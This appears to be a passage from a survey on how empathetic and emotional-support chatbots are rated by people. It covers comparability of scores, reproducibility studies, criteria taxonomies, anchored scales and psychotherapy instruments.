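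*StyEmp* also lists specific suggestions among the things that can earn a 5 for empathy. *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (2022), which introduced the chatbot SEEK, asked raters whether the model responds "empathetically enough or give suggestions". Advising the woman to tell one friendly colleague might therefore raise a chatbot's empathy score in these two studies, but it would score 0 on EPITOME.

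### Wins against different baselines

A chatbot's win rate depends on which system it is compared with. The 2025 paper *CARE* (not the 2022 paper of the same name) compared an emotional support chatbot with three baselines on 100 test cases. Three annotators with PhD-level expertise in psychology preferred its replies 84% of the time against the ESConv baseline, 91% against AugESC and 68% against ExTES. A reader who saw each figure in a separate paper might think they described three chatbots of very different quality.

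Ties can mislead just as much. The table compares SEEK's results for coherence with those in *CEM* (2021), a paper on another empathetic chatbot.

| Comparison | Won | Lost | Neither | Won, leaving out "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEK against MIME | 24.3% | 17.1% | 58.6% | 59% |
| CEM against MoEL | 53.6% | 37.6% | 8.8% | 59% |

CEM and SEEK have about the same win rate when ties are left out. When ties are counted, CEM's win rate is more than twice as high, because SEEK's annotators could choose "Tie" when two replies were hard to tell apart, and often did.

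A reader can make this correction whenever a paper reports losses as well as wins. The different baselines are harder to correct for. If raters had also compared both chatbots with a third one, a statistician could estimate how the two would score against each other, but only if the raters were similar and answered the same question.

The length of the baseline's replies can matter too. *EmPO* (2024) did not use pairwise comparisons because its models wrote replies with similar meanings, and raters were expected to favour the longer ones. MIME's replies averaged 12.8 words and CEM's 9.6, so MIME may be harder to beat than its empathy alone would suggest.

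### Single replies and whole dialogues

In *Evaluator for Emotionally Consistent Chatbots* (2021), people judged whether responses were emotionally consistent, scoring 1 for yes and 0 for no. The study reports ratings for single sentences and for whole dialogues:

| Who wrote the responses | By sentence | By dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.851 | 0.894 |
| Blenderbot | 0.862 | 0.912 |

Blenderbot scores slightly higher than people in both columns. But if one paper had reported only Blenderbot's sentence score (0.862) and another only the human dialogue score (0.894), people would have seemed more consistent. Switching from sentences to dialogues raised the scores by four or five hundredths, while the gap between Blenderbot and people was never more than two hundredths.

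Averaging the scores for single replies doesn't produce a dialogue score, because it misses repetition and contradictions between replies. If the researchers published the full dialogues, new raters can read each one from start to finish and score it. This isn't possible if the chatbot wrote only one reply to each prompt, because there is no dialogue to rate.

### Different raters and seekers

Some raters are harsher than others. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) cites a competition for Amazon's Alexa chatbots in which Amazon employees gave ratings 20% lower on average than those of ordinary users, though the two groups' scores correlated at 0.93. With a gap that size, a chatbot that users rated 4.0 would get 3.2 from employees. Ji and colleagues warn that the correlation is hard to interpret because the organisers didn't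 say how many ratings it was based on.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Users differed a lot in their average empathy ratings and in how widely their ratings varied, but they generally rated the empathetic version of an answer above the neutral one. GPT-4o had written one version to be empathetic and the other not to be, so these pairs may be easier to rank than answers from two chatbots that are both meant to be empathetic.

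Ji and colleagues correct for harshness by standardising each rater's scores:

standardised score = (score − rater's average) ÷ rater's standard deviation

If one rater gives three chatbots 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, standardising each rater's scores turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. This works well within a study, provided the researchers kept each rater's scores. It doesn't make two studies comparable, because a standardised score only describes how a chatbot did relative to the others that the rater saw, so a mediocre chatbot will get a high score if the others are terrible.

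Standardising also can't make up for what a rater doesn't know, such as whether a reply brought the seeker any relief.

Seekers affect scores as well, because some people are much harder to console than others. If one team tests P with difficult seekers and another tests C with easy ones, C may look better at consoling people only because its seekers were easier to console. Re-rating the transcripts wouldn't help, because they don't show what P would have written to the easier seekers.

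Researchers can avoid this problem by running both chatbots with the same seekers, but only while both chatbots are still available. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), for example, raters read whole conversations between one seeker and three different supporters. If the seekers are simulated, researchers also need to check that they are believable. For *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), which tests chatbots on more diverse seekers, three graduate students in clinical psychology judged whether the seekers' emotional reactions were psychologically plausible.

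### How often repeated evaluations agree

Scores differ between studies with different protocols, and they also change when researchers try to repeat a study exactly. In the ReproHum project, laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language technology, using information supplied by the original authors. Each usually repeats the rating of one quality on one dataset.

*The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) report 22 repeat experiments by partner laboratories. In 11 of them, every pair of systems kept its original order. Across all 22, 116 of 154 pairs (75%) kept their order, compared with about half expected by chance. This count gives more weight to studies with many systems and uses the stricter of two scoring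 rules for one experiment.

One experiment shows very clearly why comparing scores across studies is risky. Raters scored the fluency of computer-written scientific definitions from 1 to 4, and two laboratories repeated the experiment:

| System | Original | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.57 | 2.40 |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 2.28 | 1.81 |

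SVM scores at least half a point higher than GeDi in all three columns. But GeDi's original score of 3.20 is higher than SVM's score in either repeat. Someone who compared GeDi's original score with SVM's score from a repeat would wrongly rank GeDi above SVM, even though all three groups of raters judged the same texts for the same quality.

Sometimes the ranking of the systems changes too. In an experiment on how well rewritten sentences kept their meaning, the system that ranked first of six, with 90 out of 100, came last in the repeat, with 46. In another experiment, raters scored how informative meeting summaries were. Of the 21 pairs of systems, one repeat ranked 18 in the same order as the original study, and the other ranked only 12 in the same order. Each version of that study had four raters.

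Belz and colleagues found that results tended to repeat better when there were more raters and when raters compared systems instead of scoring each one separately. The 26 sets of experiments also differed in many other ways, so these patterns don't prove that either practice made the results repeat better.

None of these experiments rated counselling or empathetic replies. The closest evidence comes from Ji and colleagues, who repeated their own evaluation of ten general chatbots. Crowd workers chatted with a bot about a topic of their choice, then rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that the conversation was interesting. Each worker also chatted with a bot that gave random, garbled replies. The researchers excluded anyone who didn't rate this bot significantly lower than the others, which removed 31% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second.

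The chatbots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969. For 82% of chatbot pairs, the two runs gave the same result on whether one was significantly better. This is encouraging, but the same team did both runs on the same platform with strict checks, while most counselling studies have far fewer raters and no such checks. Some of the chatbots were also much better than others, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

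Poor practice explains some of the failures elsewhere. Thomson, Reiter and Belz report flaws in every experiment they selected to repeat, including loading the wrong system's texts and excluding participants ad hoc (*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*). Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) add in *Natural Language Generation* that part of the difficulty may be inherent, since it is unclear whether a text has an objective quality to measure.

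### Pooling scores in a review or leaderboard

A review that averages results from many studies can reduce the effect of chance. In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) recommend combining comparable studies in this way, because otherwise identical experiments can sample different texts or raters. They say such reviews barely exist in the field.

The studies do have to be comparable, as P and C show. Suppose two studies each test both chatbots. The one that defines helpfulness as advice finds P ahead by 1.4, and the one that defines it as relief finds C ahead by 1.1. A reviewer who pools the differences gets a lead for P of

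(1.4 − 1.1) ÷ 2 = 0.15

and would probably conclude that the chatbots hardly differ, which is wrong under either definition. Using differences between chatbots takes care of harsh raters, because the harshness affects both chatbots, but it does nothing about the definitions.

Adding studies can make the problem worse, because the pooled result depends on which definition is more popular among researchers, and it will look more certain as the number of studies grows. With three studies of relief and one of advice, the pooled result is a lead of 0.48 for C. With three of advice and one of relief, it is a lead of 0.78 for P. A reviewer can avoid this by grouping the studies by definition and pooling within each group, but this leaves out every study that gives no definition.

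A leaderboard that copies scores from papers has all these problems. It would list P at 4.3 and C at 4.2 under "helpfulness" without showing that the two scores measure different things. If the organisers instead collect new ratings for every chatbot under one protocol, they avoid most of these problems, although the ranking still depends on the definition they choose.

### Do rankings within one study survive?

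Researchers could argue that these problems matter little because most papers only need to show that one chatbot beats another in the same test. Both chatbots are scored by the same raters, on the same scale and with the same definition, so a harsh rater or an odd scale has little effect on the comparison. The fluency experiment supports this, because every score fell in the repeats but the ranking stayed the same. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish between choosing the best system and finding out how good it is, and think current evaluations focus on choosing.

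Rankings are safer than scores, but a ranking applies only to the definition used. A perfectly run study of advice will rank P above C, but that is no reason to recommend P to someone who wants comfort.

The ranking of systems can also depend on the raters, even when the definition stays the same. In one ReproHum experiment, three people ranked three systems by how well their explanations of fact-checks covered the important points. The system that came first in the original study also came first in one repeat, but it came last in the other, which also had three raters. Belz and Thomson have doubts about the original scores because neither laboratory could recalculate them from the raw data, but the two repeats also disagree with each other.

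The evidence on prompts is more reassuring, at least for casual chat. Ji and colleagues ran a third round in which workers discussed a set topic instead of choosing one. Some raw scores changed, but the overall scores correlated at 0.984 with those from the first round. Prompts could matter more in counselling. Raters will probably prefer P if most of the test messages ask what to do about a debt or a difficult boss, but they may well prefer C if most come from people who have just been bereaved.

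Small leads may not survive even with identical prompts. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, the median human evaluation covers 100 texts, which is often too few to detect small differences. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each chatbot has 100 independently rated replies, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14

so a lead of less than about 0.28 could easily be chance. P's lead of 1.4 on advice is safe. A lead of 0.15 isn't.

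### When two scores are comparable

Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, write that under current reporting standards it is generally unclear which evaluations are comparable. A direct comparison of two scores from different studies is reasonable if:

- both papers print the definition or question that raters saw, and the two ask for the same thing
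- the scales have the same anchors, or differ only in range
- raters judged the same unit, with the same amount of the conversation in view
- the raters had similar knowledge and instructions, and were about equally strict
- the seekers or prompts were the same, or similar in topic and difficulty
- for win rates, the baseline and the treatment of ties were the same
- the gap is clearly larger than the uncertainty in both scores.

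Few pairs of published studies will meet all seven conditions. The one about strictness is especially hard to check, because papers rarely include anything that would show how strict the raters were. A chatbot that appears in both studies can help. Suppose both teams used the same definition and also tested chatbot R, which scored 3.6 in P's study and 3.0 in C's. P would lead R by 0.7 and C would lead R by 1.2, which suggests that C is better although its raw score is lower. This assumes that the raters in C's study were stricter with every chatbot by about the same amount.

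If the definitions differ, including the same chatbot in both studies doesn't help, and the best option is to rate the saved replies again. One group of raters could read P's and C's replies to the same messages and score advice and relief separately. But researchers often don't publish the replies. In a random sample of 20 papers, Belz and colleagues found only one that published both the texts that raters saw and the form they filled in.

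## Ways to make the definitions comparable

To make ratings easier to compare, some researchers publish standard lists of qualities, and some have designed forms for reporting what raters were asked. Others define each point on the rating scale or borrow instruments from psychotherapy research. Readers can use the reporting forms to check whether two studies rated the same thing, but ensuring that they do requires a shared definition.

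### Liang and Li's five criteria

After their survey of chatbot papers, Liang and Li proposed five standard criteria for rating a single reply:

| Criterion | Definition |
|---|---|
| Readability | How easily someone can understand the reply |
| Relevance | How well the reply connects with the context |
| Consistency | How far the reply agrees with known information, such as the conversation so far and common sense |
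| Informativeness | How much new information the reply contains |
| Naturalness | How plausible it is that a person wrote the reply |

The researchers gathered definitions from dictionaries, education and linguistics papers, and chatbot papers. A small group of experts then chose or rewrote one definition for each label. Besides fluency, the researchers left out grammaticality because software can check it, overall quality because they found it too vague, and engagingness because a rater can't judge it from one reply.

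The list takes almost no effort to use, and it would stop researchers from using "coherence" to mean relevance in one paper and consistency in another. But it has a large gap for counselling, because Liang and Li left empathy and emotion out of their analysis on the grounds that only researchers testing emotional chatbots use those criteria.

Their definition of informativeness is also a poor fit. "That sounds humiliating on top of the disappointment" gives the woman who failed her driving test almost no new information, so it should score low, while a long explanation of how examiners mark a test should score high even if she never asked for it. Adopting this definition would also add another meaning of informativeness to the six already in use, although it is fairly close to Zhou and colleagues' "varied and detailed".

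Liang and Li say their five criteria don't overlap, but they describe naturalness as an overall judgement that involves several aspects of a reply. If a reply contradicts itself, raters may mark it down for both consistency and naturalness, because the contradiction also makes the reply seem less likely to be human.

The field doesn't seem to have switched to "readability", since fluency still came first in Yang and colleagues' count of human ratings.

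### How QCET places a criterion

*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) provides standard names and definitions for many qualities, arranged by what raters judge, rather than recommending a few labels.

As Yang and colleagues describe it, QCET has 111 specific criteria, and three properties determine where each one belongs:

1. **Frame of reference.** Raters may judge a text in its own right, against the input, against a target text such as a human-written reply, or against something external such as medical facts.
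2. **Type of quality.** Some qualities have a point at which a text is fully correct, while others only allow raters to say that one text is better than another.
3. **Aspect.** Raters may judge the form of a text, its content, or both.

A researcher can classify a quality by these properties rather than by its label. For example, *CheerBots* used "fluency" to mean correct grammar. Raters can judge grammar without seeing the seeker's message, a sentence without errors is fully correct, and only the form matters, so this "fluency" belongs with grammaticality. Zhao and colleagues' "fluency" also covered coherence, so it belongs in a different category.

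*Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) lists three uses for the taxonomy: establishing whether existing evaluations are comparable, designing new ones, and checking compliance with regulations. The first is possible only if the paper reporting an evaluation gives enough detail to place its criterion in the taxonomy, and many papers don't.

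The system also takes time to learn. In *QCET*, Belz, Mille and colleagues describe an earlier standard list as unwieldy and hard to learn, and offer an interactive tool to address this. They note that researchers still used widely differing names and definitions four years after the 2020 papers on this problem.

Yang and colleagues' sorting of labels is an informal test of how well QCET covers what researchers measure. At the first attempt, at least 5,111 of the 7,418 labels (69%) had no strong match among the 111 criteria. The LLM had no definitions to work from, and a name such as "quality" is hard to place without one, so this figure probably overstates the gaps in QCET.

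QCET's extended list of 117 criteria has a single category for empathy. In counselling, this category puts ratings of warmth together with ratings of understanding. Researchers would need to divide it before they could use QCET to tell whether two empathy scores are comparable.

### Three questions on a reporting form

Three of the questions in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* cover much the same properties. Belz, Mille and Howcroft's 2020 classification of evaluation methods is the source for them. For each quality, researchers choose one answer to each question:

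- **What type of quality is it?** "Correctness" is for qualities with a general test of when a text is fully correct. "Goodness" is for those where raters can only say which text is better. "Features" is for properties such as being specific, where more can be better or worse depending on the purpose.
- **Which aspect of the text do raters assess?** The options are form, content, or both.
- **What do they judge it against?** The options are nothing outside the text, the input, or something external to the system.

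AugESC and MentalBench both have a quality called informativeness. From their published definitions, someone could fill in the form like this:

| Question | AugESC | MentalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Type of quality | Goodness: a fuller description of the problem is better | Goodness: more useful suggestions are better |
| Aspect | Content | Content |
| Judged against | Nothing outside the text | The input, meaning the user's message |

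The last row differs because GPT-J wrote both sides of the AugESC dialogues. The seeker's description is part of the text being rated, so raters can judge how detailed it is from that text alone. In MentalBench, a person wrote the message and the chatbot wrote only the reply, so raters have to check the suggestions against what the user said. Because of this difference, the two scores aren't comparable.

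The three questions can show that two ratings differ, but not that they are the same. Rashkin and colleagues' empathy question was about understanding, while MentalBench's definition is about warmth, validation and concern. Yet both would probably get the same three answers: goodness, both form and content, and judged against the input.

To cover this gap, researchers also copy into the datasheet, word for word, the label that raters saw, the definition and the question. Another field shows whether a score rates the text itself or measures its effect on something outside the system. The ESConv and AugESC teams both defined helpfulness as relief, but the ESConv seekers reported feeling better themselves, which is an effect on a person, while the AugESC students' scores concerned distress described in a text.

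The main drawback of the datasheet is the time it takes to complete. It has 28 general questions and another 17 for each quality, so a study that rates seven qualities, as MentalBench does, would need 147 answers. Many would be the same for every quality and could be copied. A team that doesn't want to complete the whole form could still print each quality's label, definition and rating question in an appendix, which would take a few minutes and give readers the details they most often lack.

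Some researchers do complete the form. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), which presents a set of paired sentences for testing language models on Quebec French, includes a filled-in copy. Counselling papers more commonly print a scoring guide in an appendix.

### Scales with a description for every point

An anchored scale is more useful to raters than a one-line definition because it also describes the difference between a 3 and a 4. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* has an anchored scale for each of its 14 qualities. The table below paraphrases the one for guided exploration, which is how well a supporter helps the seeker explain and understand the problem. The right-hand column gives invented examples of what a supporter might do for the woman who failed her driving test.

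| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost no exploration; goes straight to conclusions, advice or generic comfort | Tells her to book another test |
| 2 | A few questions, but mechanical, closed, abrupt or unsuited to the seeker's state | Asks "Was it the parking?" and then "Was the examiner rude?" |
| 3 | Basic questions about events, feelings or needs, but little help in understanding the problem | Asks what happened and how she feels, then changes the subject |
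| 4 | Natural open questions, clarification or summaries that help the seeker say more, adjusted to the answers | Asks what she dreads most about tomorrow, sums up her answer and asks about her manager |
| 5 | Follows the seeker's pace from events to emotions, needs, relationships or possible actions, without pressure or early advice | Does the same, slows down when her answers get short, and helps her work out what she wants from her colleagues |

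With this guide, a rater who sees several questions in a row can't give a high score just because the supporter seems interested. Some cases are still unclear, such as when a supporter explores the problem well but offers one piece of advice too early. That rules out a 5, but the description of a 4 doesn't mention advice, so raters have to decide how much it matters.

Writing good anchors is harder than it looks. For Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ESC-Eval*, a program played people in distress and talked to 14 LLMs, and annotators scored the dialogues from 0 to 4 on seven qualities. The anchors have several problems:

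- **Information** partly rewards the number of suggestions. A supporter who gives fewer than five gets at most a 3, even if all of them are very effective.
- **Fluency and diversity** have the same description for a 3, which is about readability and has nothing to do with diverse expression.
- **Skill** depends on how many of five elements the supporter provides. Two of these are empathy and information, which also have their own scores, so the three ratings will tend to rise and fall together.

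On the information scale, a chatbot that gave the woman one excellent idea for tomorrow would lose a point for not giving her more. Anyone who adopted the scale because it was detailed would also be choosing to reward quantity.

Some of these definitions may already be spreading. Fu and colleagues' appendix definitions of information and human-likeness are close to those in *ESC-Eval*, but their definition of information uses "adequacy" instead of "quantity". This is probably an improvement, but the two information scores may not be comparable as a result.

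### Do anchors improve agreement?

These studies provide limited evidence. In *ESC-Eval*, one annotator scored each dialogue and another person reviewed the result, so there were no independent pairs of scores to compare. The work was also slow, taking ten annotators two weeks to score the dialogues and five reviewers another two weeks to check them.

Zhao and colleagues trained an LLM judge on the annotators' 59,654 scores. On dialogues held back for testing, it matched the annotators' exact score about 71% of the time and came within one point about 99% of the time. The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on fluency in one of the two languages tested, the model came within one point 93% of the time even before this training, when it matched the exact score only 32% of the time. These results show that the annotators scored consistently enough for a model to learn to predict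 their scores, but not that two people working separately would agree.

Fu and colleagues report substantial agreement between GPT-4o and each of two human annotators, measured by weighted kappa. But all three followed the same criteria, so the study can't show how well they would have agreed with less guidance. A direct test would have two similar groups of raters score the same replies, one with a full guide and the other with only the label and the ends of the scale.

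Some disagreements would survive even a perfect guide, because raters know different things. In a test for *EmoHarbor*, 50 people discussed a personal problem with up to five chatbots each and rated the conversations, which produced 183 usable dialogues. LLM judges then rated the same dialogues. Some saw only the text, some also saw a profile of the user, and some had the profile plus an account of the user's internal state. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B, the judge that the team chose:

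| What the judge saw | Average correlation with users' ratings, over ten qualities |
|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.35 |
| Conversation and user profile | 0.43 |
| Conversation, profile and internal state | 0.48 |

The qualities were the same in all three conditions, so the improvement came from knowing more about the user, which an outside rater can't learn from a better definition.

In Chi and colleagues' framework, raters record whether a reply contains a behaviour, such as taking the user's side, separately from how strong it is. Researchers can then tell whether one rater missed the behaviour or the two disagreed about its strength. With a single score for balanced support, a 2 from one rater and a 4 from another wouldn't show whether the first rater saw something the second missed.

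### Instruments from psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers have measured conversations between therapists and clients for decades. One widely used instrument is the Working Alliance Inventory, which Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published in 1989. It measures how well a client and therapist work together, in three parts: whether they agree on the goals of therapy, agree on what to do in sessions to reach them, and trust and like each other.

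The original inventory has 36 statements, 12 for each part, and a later short version has 12 in total. Clients rate how often each statement is true of their therapy, for example that the therapist appreciates them or that the two of them are working towards goals they both accept. Therapists and observers have their own forms. Horvath and Greenberg had experts judge whether the statements fitted the three parts, then tested the inventory in real counselling and compared its scores with other measures and with clients' outcomes.

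Researchers can measure the therapist's skill with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). A trained observer listens to part of a session and scores empathy, partnership, encouraging talk of change, and softening "sustain talk" from 1 to 5. Each point on the scale has a written description. The observer also counts behaviours such as questions, reflections and attempts to persuade. When Theresa Moyers and co-authors tested the fourth version, four trained students coded 50 recordings of real sessions, and their agreement was good to excellent on most measures.

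The experts in Kiuchi and colleagues' study had no shared training on the scales, and they agreed poorly on these same four qualities. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the study's AI clients were also unusually compliant. Still, the comparison suggests that a team needs to copy an instrument's rater training as well as its scales to get its published reliability.

Researchers can also take ideas from clinical practice without adopting a tested instrument. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) draws on two frameworks for its LLM judge's scoring guide. NURSE is a set of steps for responding to emotion (naming, understanding, respecting, supporting and exploring), and OARS is a set of counselling skills (open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries). The judge checks whether a reply acknowledges feelings, reflects the user's experience accurately, stays respectful,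 conveys warmth, and keeps to safe boundaries.

NURSE and OARS both include asking about the person's experience, which none of the LLM judge's five criteria covers. That is reasonable for a study of emotional validation, but a high score doesn't show good use of either framework as a whole. The human raters in the same study rated six different qualities, including mindful presence and perceived validation, so readers can't compare the LLM's scores with the human ones quality by quality.

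### Does a therapist scale work for a chatbot?

Some statements in the Working Alliance Inventory depend on assumptions that may not hold for a chatbot. A user who finds a chatbot warm and easy to confide in could still disagree that it appreciates them, because they don't believe a program can appreciate anyone. The low score would then reflect the user's view of computers. Agreement on goals is also hard to rate after a single chat about a driving test in which the user and the chatbot never set any goals.

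Rewording the statements may solve this, but the new version then needs its own tests. An actual client also has to fill in the client form, because it records the bond that person felt. A crowd worker who reads a transcript can use an observer form instead.

Arnaout and colleagues provide questions that can help to organise such tests. They divide mental health tools into those that assess people, those that intervene, and those that summarise information for professionals, and they give separate questions on validity (does the tool do what it should?) and reliability (does it do so consistently?) for each type. A rating scale is itself a tool for assessment, so the questions for that type can be applied to it:

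| Question about an assessment tool | What to check for an alliance scale used with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Does it match other measures of the same thing? | Users with high scores also describe a good working relationship in interviews |
| Does it stay distinct from measures of other things? | The score isn't simply a rating of fluent writing or a pleasant app |
| Is it related to outcomes outside the test? | Users with higher scores feel or function better some weeks later |
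| Is it stable over time? | Scores stay similar when the user and the chatbot haven't changed |
| Does it work across populations? | The statements mean the same in other cultures and to neurodivergent users |
| Do its parts work together? | Answers to the statements about the bond agree with each other |

Arnaout and colleagues warn that a near-perfect match with an existing scale isn't always desirable, because established scales have their own limits. For example, it would be undesirable for a chatbot version to copy every assumption about human therapists.

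They ask different questions about a chatbot that is meant to help people: whether it produces the intended change without harmful side effects, and whether it improves wellbeing, relationships or work. A chatbot could score high on a valid alliance scale and still fail on both. In their view, no single score can capture all the benefits and risks, so researchers need several measures.

### One standard, or a shared core?

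A standard can do harm if its definition is poor. If every team had adopted *ESC-Eval*'s information scale, their scores would be easier to compare, but developers would have a reason to make chatbots list at least five suggestions. The more widely researchers use a flawed scale, the more work they must redo when they replace it.

A standard may also suit some seekers better than others. *EmoHarbor* gives the example of two people who are each told "Don't be too hard on yourself" after a bad presentation. One may take it as encouragement, while the other, a perfectionist, may feel that it belittles their sense of responsibility. Culture could also matter. A seeker who expects firm guidance might find a string of open questions evasive, but the guided exploration scale would score them highly. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* covers only Chinese conversations and says that its scales need testing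 in other languages and cultures.

The qualities worth rating also depend on the type of support. A chatbot that helps someone prepare for a difficult meeting should probably give practical advice, while one that keeps a grieving person company may not need to give any. A single required list of qualities would either leave out something important or make teams rate qualities that don't apply.

These are good arguments against having only one set of scales, but studies can still share core definitions, word for word, and add their own. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* does this with the ten scales from *EmoHarbor*. The team asked counsellors who had tried the scales which ones overlapped and what was missing, then kept all ten and wrote four new ones, including guided exploration.

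The added scales showed a weakness that several of the original ones would not have shown. With difficult simulated seekers, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.18 for human-likeness and 4.32 for consistency, but only 2.04 for guided exploration. Because the ten original scales remain, researchers can also compare results on them across studies, provided the raters and seekers are similar enough.

Even in this reuse, the scale for how well a reply fits the user's background and situation has two names: "response appropriateness" in the main text and "personalization" in the appendix. A shared core therefore needs fixed names as well as fixed definitions. It also needs version numbers, so that a team can correct a poor definition openly. The datasheet's designers planned this for their own form, with a new number and a log entry for each change.

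Scores from a new version of a scale would not be directly comparable with older ones, but researchers could partly solve this by having the same raters score a sample of replies with both versions. If the new information scale no longer gave higher scores for more suggestions, comparing the two sets of scores would show which chatbots had gained most from giving long lists.
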